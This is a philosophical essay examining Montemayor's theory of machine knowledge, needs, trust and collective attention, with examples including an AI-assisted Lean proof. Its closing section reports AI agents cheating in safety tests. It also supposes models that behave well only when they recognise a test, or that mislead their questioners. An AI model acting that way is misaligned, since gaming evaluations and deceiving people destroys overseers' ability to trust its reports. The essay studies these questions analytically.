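The philosopher Paul Boghossian agrees that inference is a mental action for which people are responsible. He distinguishes it from an argument, which is only a set of propositions. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion. Otherwise, someone who jumped from the axioms of arithmetic straight to Fermat's last theorem, which Boghossian says follows from them, would count as having inferred it. But if taking the premises to support the conclusion were itself an inference, it would require a further taking, and so on without end. Boghossian stops this regress with intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. He allows the taking to be tacit in quick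 everyday reasoning. He thinks children make inferences, but animals and computers only do something similar.

Montemayor replies that an impression is something that happens to a person, which makes it an odd basis for a mental action. Having an experience also doesn't give anyone an ability. A baseball player can feel certain that he will hit a home run and still be unable to do it. If tacit taking is enough for a child, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for an animal with much the same perceptual needs.

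Montemayor's best example of sophisticated reasoning that seems to be tacit from the start is syntax. A child who hears "The dog that the cat chased ran away" can tell that the cat did the chasing, though she has never had a vivid impression of the rules she relies on, which linguists need years of training to state. The example challenges Boghossian, who, as Montemayor reads him, holds that tacit guidance begins as conscious intuition and then becomes habitual.

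Boghossian could reply that working out syntax happens in a part of the child, like the processing in her retina, and is not inference. Montemayor can answer that the child is listening in order to understand. The example is harder to reconcile with the standard he set in 2019, when he argued that an inference must be available for the thinker to assess. A speaker can tell that a sentence sounds wrong, but she can't inspect the steps that led her to think so. In 2023 he asks only that assessment be possible in principle, a requirement that much ordinary computing may meet.

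It's also unclear whether attention can do what Boghossian wanted intuition to do. Montemayor says that an agent who reasons well appreciates that her representational and rational needs have been satisfied. But people can feel just as satisfied with a bad argument. The good cases differ in that the ability behind them is reliable. That may be enough for a reliabilist, but probably not for Boghossian, who wanted the thinker herself to grasp why her conclusion follows.

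### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing considered building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. He thought rewards and punishments could be only part of its education. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to have "unemotional" channels of communication as well, such as a symbolic language, and suggested that it might have a system of logic built in.

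Montemayor thinks a machine could know things without phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, if it attended to them because it needed to get them right. In his view, knowledge serves representational and rational needs, and agents satisfy those needs through attention. Psychologists have found that people can attend to things without consciously experiencing them. A driver who is thinking about dinner still responds to the traffic, and Montemayor regards those responses as part of what she is doing. Like Turing, he wants to keep subjective experience out of the definition of intelligence because nobody else can observe it. He also suggests that a machine might reason better without feelings to distract it.

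The driver attends to the traffic unconsciously, but she is conscious of other things, including where she is going. Her example therefore doesn't quite show that something conscious of nothing at all could attend to traffic. Montemayor needs a further argument that the conscious part of her mind is not what makes the rest of it hers.

Montemayor doubts that the child machine could be a moral agent. Recognising that someone is upset is different from sharing the feeling, and psychopaths can be very good at recognising it. A machine might also be good at this and act on what it recognised, but he argues that sharing a feeling depends on emotional needs, which come from having a living body. The same machine could therefore be an IEI as a knower but no more than an EEI in moral matters.

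He also claims that present-day machine learning is roughly the training by reward that Turing criticised. This describes language models, including GPT-3, poorly, because they learn mostly by predicting text. Every word in the text corrects the prediction, so the number of rewards doesn't limit what they can learn in the way Turing had in mind.

### Where a machine's needs would come from

The child machine would still have to get its needs from somewhere. Montemayor says that current systems have no needs of their own because their motivations come entirely from people. But the origin of a need doesn't settle whose need it is. People don't choose to need food or an accurate idea of where the cliff edge is; evolution gave them these needs. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd for the farmers' own purposes, but the urge to herd still belongs to the dog.

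In his glossary, Montemayor describes cognitive needs as conditions for maintaining an agent's well-being. This suggests a better test: whether things can go badly for the system itself. If the slide classifier makes mistakes, patients may suffer, but the classifier is no worse off. A robot that had to find its own electricity might be different, because it would stop working if it misjudged where the charger was. Montemayor allows that maintenance could play a role for AI similar to the one biological needs play for animals.

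Robot vacuum cleaners already find their own chargers, but few people would call them knowers. Montemayor could say that they have too few needs, or that they cannot weigh one need against another. He draws on the eighteenth-century materialist Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who held that organisms with more needs have more intelligence and that beings with no needs have no minds. This makes the difference between a vacuum cleaner and a knower a matter of degree, and Montemayor does not say how many needs a machine must have to be a knower.

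La Mettrie was writing about organisms, and perhaps only living things have needs. A plant can be healthy or sick without feeling anything, but it is alive. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI whom Montemayor discusses, points out that a computer can model a metabolism but doesn't have one. If minds require life, and life requires metabolism, then no computer can be intelligent. Montemayor replies that life is necessary for phenomenal consciousness but not for intelligence. In replying this way, he assumes that something lifeless can have representational and rational needs, which Boden's argument puts in doubt.

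Needs would also be hard to detect, since an EEI and an IEI can succeed equally often. Montemayor can't reject consciousness as unobservable and then rely on something equally hidden. But researchers could at least look for signs of needs, such as what a system does when nobody has given it a task, or what it will give up to avoid being wrong.

### AI that serves people

Russell proposes building beneficial machines, meaning ones whose actions can be expected to achieve human objectives. Montemayor thinks this creates a dilemma, because a genuinely intelligent machine has needs of its own, so its makers can't count on it to serve theirs, while a machine that only serves theirs is automation. On the AITEC Podcast, he says that an AI completely under its user's control would not really be intelligent. Taken at face value, this seems to imply that an AI can't both be useful and know things.

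That conclusion is too strong. Mika examines samples because the hospital pays her to, and she still knows what is in them. The sheepdog serves the farmer and knows where the sheep are. Both pursue someone else's objectives while having needs of their own, including the need to get things right. A machine could be like this too. It might let the hospital decide which slides to read but refuse to report a result that the evidence didn't support. Montemayor accepts that an intelligent agent can be subservient to some degree. His argument rules out only complete subservience, so it excludes machines that have no needs beyond their users' objectives, not every useful machine.

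Russell might object that engineers would have installed the machine's need for accuracy to serve people, but breeders shaped the sheepdog's needs for much the same reason. The real difficulty for him is practical. A machine that cared about accuracy for its own sake might sometimes put it ahead of what its users wanted, and the users would have to decide how much of that to accept.

### The Riemann proof

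Mathematical discovery is among Montemayor's clearest examples of inferential attention. He says Descartes could sense that algebra and geometry had to be connected, although nothing in a figure's appearance reveals the connection. Descartes's tacit knowledge of mathematics guided his search and let him recognize which questions were worth asking.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture central to the study of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own check of all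 175,187 files found no errors.

This doesn't make Claude a knower on Montemayor's account, since an EEI may outperform any human mathematician and still not be a knower. The Lean files are also an argument in Boghossian's sense, not an inference, so checking them shows that the conclusion follows but not that any agent drew it. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks don't explain the proof either. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

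How the work came about is more relevant, because Montemayor thinks that intelligent agents choose their problems, and people chose this one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a member of staff told Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it unexpectedly improved a long-standing result about how many of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whom Axios quotes in *AI is changing math* (2026), said Claude's work showed that AI could do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". According to a Quanta article that Torres summarises, an expert guided Claude through months of repeated work to produce the November proof. Claude's earlier progress on a neighbouring problem looks like the kind of choice Montemayor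 has in mind, but it happened during a task that someone else had set, so it is weak evidence that Claude needed to know anything.

The proof does challenge his claim that general intelligence requires attention. He makes this claim partly because attention lets an agent find what is relevant and ignore everything else. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so finding it meant picking out useful results from an enormous literature. Alpöge no doubt did some of this himself. If Claude did a substantial part of it, either Claude attends to things or a system can find what is relevant in mathematics without attending. Montemayor can accept the second possibility, because his definition of EEI allows it. But then attention explains how people make mathematical discoveries and is not a requirement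 for making them.

Poor results in other kinds of research would not show that a model has no needs, either. If a model could prove hard theorems but wrote research reports that missed their own key findings, the reason might be that no program can check whether a report has found what matters in the way that Lean can check whether a proof is complete.

One would expect such reports from a model that lacked a sense of what is important. But Montemayor could treat them as evidence that the model was an EEI only if he also let better reports count against that claim. If the next model picked out the key findings every time, he would still ask whether it had needed to find them.

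## Trust in AI and the turn to collective attention, 2023 to 2026

Most people who ask an AI a question want to know whether to believe the answer, not whether the AI needed to find it. In his 2023 book, Montemayor connects these questions by distinguishing trust in an agent from reliance on a mechanism. A family relies on its fridge to keep the milk cold, though the fridge has no motivation to do so. Trusting a teacher is different because she succeeds through her own motivation and skill. She can also tell which problems matter, so she may notice that a pupil has asked the wrong question.

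People can rely on one another without trusting one another. In a 1986 example from the philosopher Annette Baier, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed their trust, because he didn't keep his habits for their benefit. Trust in Baier's sense therefore requires an agent whose motives include some concern for the person who depends on that agent. Montemayor's account seems to need the same requirement, since a confidence trickster is motivated and skilled and knows which problems matter.

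### Believing what a machine reports

Suppose the hospital's slide classifier has matched specialists' readings on 9,900 of 10,000 slides from adult patients. A doctor can reasonably rely on it for the next adult. If a slide then arrives from a newborn, the classifier still produces a score, even though the test results don't cover newborns. Mika, the technician, might notice that the cells look unfamiliar and tell the doctor to ask someone else. The doctor has to keep track of the classifier's limits herself when she relies on it, but she leaves some of that work to Mika when she trusts Mika.

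On the 2017 theory, the doctor can still know what is in an adult's sample by using the classifier, because she is good at choosing and reading instruments. She can know a patient's temperature from a thermometer in the same way. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower can share the credit for knowing it with the passer-by, but the doctor can't share credit with a classifier that has no aims. She may owe some of it to the engineers who tested the classifier.

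A sceptic could say listeners need only a track record. Pupils seldom know why their teacher went into teaching, but they soon find out whether she is usually right. The objection is awkward for Montemayor because he is a reliabilist himself. Engineers can also train a classifier to flag slides unlike those it was trained on. If it flags the newborn's slide, the doctor gets the same warning Mika would have given, whether or not the classifier cares about anything.

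Montemayor's best reply is that a track record supports a prediction only where the new case resembles the old ones. If the doctor knows that Mika wants her to have the right answer, she can expect Mika to take care even with a slide unlike any either of them has seen. Motives then matter to the listener because they give her grounds to expect good conduct in cases unlike those in the record. This claim is more modest than Montemayor's, and it leaves open whether good engineering could give her equally strong grounds.

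### AI as a collective agent

An institution may be a better comparison for AI than a teacher. In *Are AIs Essentially Collective Agents?*, the sixth chapter of the book, Montemayor compares AI with banks, governments and scientific agencies such as NASA. These also gather information and make decisions, and people depend on them without knowing anyone who works there. He thinks the comparison deserves serious consideration because AI fits individual human psychology so badly. It also has a legal use, because if AI came under corporate law, the authorities could monitor it to some extent and would have a familiar way to assign responsibility.

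Some collectives only add up votes or other inputs by a fixed rule. Others have abilities and even something like a character, which is why people complain about an incompetent intelligence agency or a racist police force. Montemayor expects a collective AI that only followed fixed rules to be brittle, since its rules for combining information might not suit a new situation, and easy for outsiders to take over. People resist outside influence because their abilities work together to serve their own aims, which the 2017 theory calls cognitive integration. A collective AI would have to be integrated in the same way before anyone should trust it, and Montemayor thinks this would be harder for a dispersed system than for a person.

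Montemayor places such systems among knowers using a classification by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman divides social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another, into three spheres: individuals evaluating social evidence, such as testimony; groups that reach collective judgments; and systems of practices and institutions that affect what their members believe. Montemayor and Garrett Mindt added an AI counterpart to each.

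| Sphere | Human example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and social evidence | A patient deciding whether to believe a doctor | AlphaGo, which learned the game of Go partly from games people had played |
| Groups that reach judgments | A court or a corporation | Two AIs with different designs developing a new drug therapy |
| Systems that affect what members believe | Scientific peer review | An AI that is itself a social institution, which did not exist in 2023 |

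Montemayor is most interested in what happens between the human and AI spheres. A team of mathematicians and AI systems working on a proof is a group, but Goldman's groups consist of people, who all form beliefs in roughly the same way. Montemayor calls the difficulty of passing knowledge between such different members the interface problem. Converting an analogue signal to a digital one loses some information, and Montemayor worries that people would similarly receive an answer but lose whatever justified it. Institutions could then become much more intelligent while the individuals who depended on them knew no more than before, a gap he calls "intelligence jet lag".

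### Proofs that nobody grasps

Montemayor's most developed example comes from mathematics. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished Cartesian proofs, which a person can grasp as a whole and see are right, from Leibnizian proofs, which anyone can check mechanically. Montemayor uses this distinction to pose a dilemma. If a real proof has to be Cartesian, mathematicians can't accept what a machine proves until they understand it. If a Leibnizian proof is enough, they have to accept conclusions without understanding how the machine reached them. He thinks only an interface between people and machines would solve the problem, and that it would require joint attention, in which both attend to the same thing for a shared purpose.

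The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since put mathematicians in the second position, which looks better than he feared. Hacking had asked who would check that a checking program was sound. In this case the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, and Rubinstein ran his own check. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, though most don't yet understand why. The dilemma therefore gives them a reason to want an interface for understanding, but they didn't need one to know the result. They didn't have to trust Claude either. Its motives, if it has any, made no difference, because the checker would have rejected a faulty proof from any source.

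Most conversations have no independent check on whether an AI has responded correctly. Someone who tells an AI to make the room as cold as it can does not want to freeze, so the system has to consider what she needs as well as what she said. Montemayor imagines the same kind of misunderstanding on a global scale, where a collective AI told to fix global warming shuts down industries that much of the population depends on.

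He also asks who would choose the questions. If people choose them all, political interests will steer the research, as they did when governments built the atomic bomb, and inquiry will be slower than it could be. If a collective AI chooses, people may not understand why it opens one line of inquiry and closes another. Montemayor wants human needs to constrain the choice, which fits the book's wider aim of basing AI policy on human rights. He accepts that this would make producing knowledge less efficient.

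Montemayor takes seriously the objection that people already depend heavily on experts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that most speakers can't tell gold from everything that resembles it, but can still talk about gold because they rely on others who can tell the difference. If some of those others were collective AIs, the arrangement might work even better. Montemayor replies that complete reliance on AI experts would frustrate most people and weaken their autonomy as knowers. He may well be right, but this loss of autonomy doesn't show that they would know less.

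### Whose needs a collective has

Montemayor allows that a collective AI could be an IEI in factual matters, with needs of its own that it satisfies by attending to things, but he denies that it could be one in moral matters. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the United States Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. He argues that even good evidence of economic harm from the ruling should have made no difference, because the dignity of children was at stake. A collective AI could assess the evidence, but in his view it could only simulate the moral concern that leads a court to set the evidence aside.

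It is hard to see how a human collective meets this standard. A court has no body and no feelings apart from those of its judges. If its moral needs are just theirs, a collective AI that included people, as Montemayor says it may, could have moral needs in the same way. If the court has needs of its own, he would have to explain why a wholly artificial collective could not have them too.

### The 2025 paper on collective attention

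Montemayor's next work on the subject was *Attention and collective interests in artificial intelligence* (2025), which he and Carolyn Dicey Jennings, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, published in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. They argue that AI is a tool that enables collective attention and is not a standalone agent.

A call for papers on collective attention in the philosophy journal *Synthese* defines it as the attention of a collective subject, such as a research group or a whole society, whereas joint attention is individuals attending together, as two friends do in front of a painting. A society can neglect a disease even though thousands of its members think about it every day.

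In *The death and rebirth of attention*, Jennings describes how attention works in one person. Evolution and upbringing give people their first interests, which often conflict. Someone who wants both to finish a letter and to look at her phone can, with effort, "press the scales" in favour of the letter. Jennings thinks this is a power of the whole person, which neurons and genes alone do not determine. In a talk for the University of Coimbra, Jennings extends the idea to groups, where all the members' shared interests together determine which of the group's competing interests prevails. Because this depends only on how the parts relate to one another, Jennings doesn't have to assume that a group has experiences or intentions.

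A town that can afford either a flood wall or a new school might use an AI system to sort comments from twenty thousand residents, so that the council can see what people care about most. On Jennings and Montemayor's view, the town would be doing the attending and the AI would be its instrument, as the microscope is Mika's. But if a company ranked the comments to keep residents scrolling, its interest in selling advertisements would affect which problem the town noticed. Jennings warns that social media already harnesses people's attention for incentives that are not their own, although she thinks the collective power it creates may also bring benefits. If she is right, regulators should ask whose interests a system promotes, which they can do without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

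Jennings's account risks counting too many things as attention. The price of wheat also results from the interests of millions of people, and it determines whether farmers plant wheat or something else, but it would be odd to say that the market attends to wheat. Jennings can answer that in attention the whole controls its parts, whereas a price may only add up people's interests. She would then need a way to tell control from addition in a group. Montemayor faced much the same difficulty in 2023 when he distinguished integrated collectives from those that merely count votes.

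In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) cite the paper and work by the philosopher Christian List for the idea that the law could treat AI systems as group agents, like corporations or their subcontractors. This fits awkwardly with calling AI a tool, because a subcontractor can sign contracts and be sued. The two descriptions are compatible if the group agent is an organisation made up of people and the AI systems they use, because the law could then hold the organisation responsible for what its systems do.

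For present systems, this mostly applies what Montemayor had already said. In 2023 he held that a company is liable for a dangerous AI for the same reason that a meat producer is liable for poor hygiene, and that no sensible lawyer would seek compensation from a truck. He also discussed a proposal that people should be able to trace anything an AI does to someone who designed or operated it, and thought that an EEI could meet this condition but a fully autonomous agent could not. The 2025 paper does change his view of the collective, which it identifies as the people whose attention AI serves. In 2023 he had treated the AI itself as the possible collective agent. If the newer view is a claim about present systems, it still leaves room for a future machine with needs of its own.

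### Rival accounts of AI agency

Other researchers are willing to call current AI systems epistemic agents because they use the term in a less demanding sense. One example is *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, most of whom work at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and can actively shape its epistemic environment. An AI archivist that reorganised a newspaper's records overnight, and so changed what historians could find, would meet this definition. The paper acknowledges the dispute over whether such systems have justified beliefs, but argues that their effects are what matter for ethics and safety.

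Marchal and colleagues use "autonomous" in this definition to mean working without much supervision, while Montemayor uses it in his to mean satisfying one's own needs through one's own abilities. The archivist could therefore be an epistemic agent by their definition and an EEI by his without contradiction. Their definition is more useful for preventing damage to the archive but less useful for deciding who deserves credit for a discovery, since it doesn't take into account whose goals the system pursues.

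They also want to base trust on things people can verify, namely demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. The last criterion sounds like virtue epistemology, but it evaluates what a system does, whereas virtue reliabilists evaluate abilities. Montemayor adds that these abilities must serve the agent's own needs.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros take the opposite position in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They start from embodied theories of mind, on which an agent is a living or lifelike system that maintains itself. They argue that language models are not autonomous agents, because a model does not produce or maintain itself by its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. Their point about goals is close to Montemayor's. But requiring self-maintenance would exclude more machines than his theory does, and it resembles Boden's argument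 from metabolism, which Montemayor rejects.

Meertens and colleagues propose setting aside the question of consciousness and measuring awareness instead, by which they mean how well a system can take in information, keep it and use it to reach its goals. Awareness in this sense doesn't require a unified subject to whom the information belongs. An evaluator could then test whether the slide classifier registers a change of stain without deciding whether it attends to slides because it needs to. Meertens and colleagues also find little guidance on when to evaluate a whole system and when to evaluate its parts. Studying firefighting drones one at a time reveals little about what the swarm can do, and studying a language model alone reveals little about what it can do when it works with search tools, other models and a human supervisor.

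### Motive and measured conduct

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat in the company's own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Montemayor would presumably classify both as EEIs, so his distinction doesn't help a user choose between them. Someone deciding which to rely on should compare their measured cheating rates.

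Even the better figure, 0.8%, doesn't justify trusting the model enough to stop checking its work. If that rate held in ordinary work and tasks were independent, an office that gave the model 100 tasks would have about a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Whether that is worse than the office's human staff would depend on how often they cut corners, which few employers measure.

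The figures also apply only to those scenarios. A model that had learned to recognise tests, and behaved well only in them, could score as well as one that never cheated. To tell which she had, a user would want to know why the model behaved as it did. That is close to a question about motive, although researchers might answer it by finding the mechanism responsible, without supposing that the model needs anything. Even a machine that needed accurate beliefs for itself might have reasons to mislead the people who asked it questions.

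The most informative evidence would come from new situations in which cheating would be advantageous and nobody seemed to be looking. People judge one another's motives in much the same way. The doctor has never observed Mika's motives, but she may remember that Mika once reported a labelling mistake of her own that no one else would have found.
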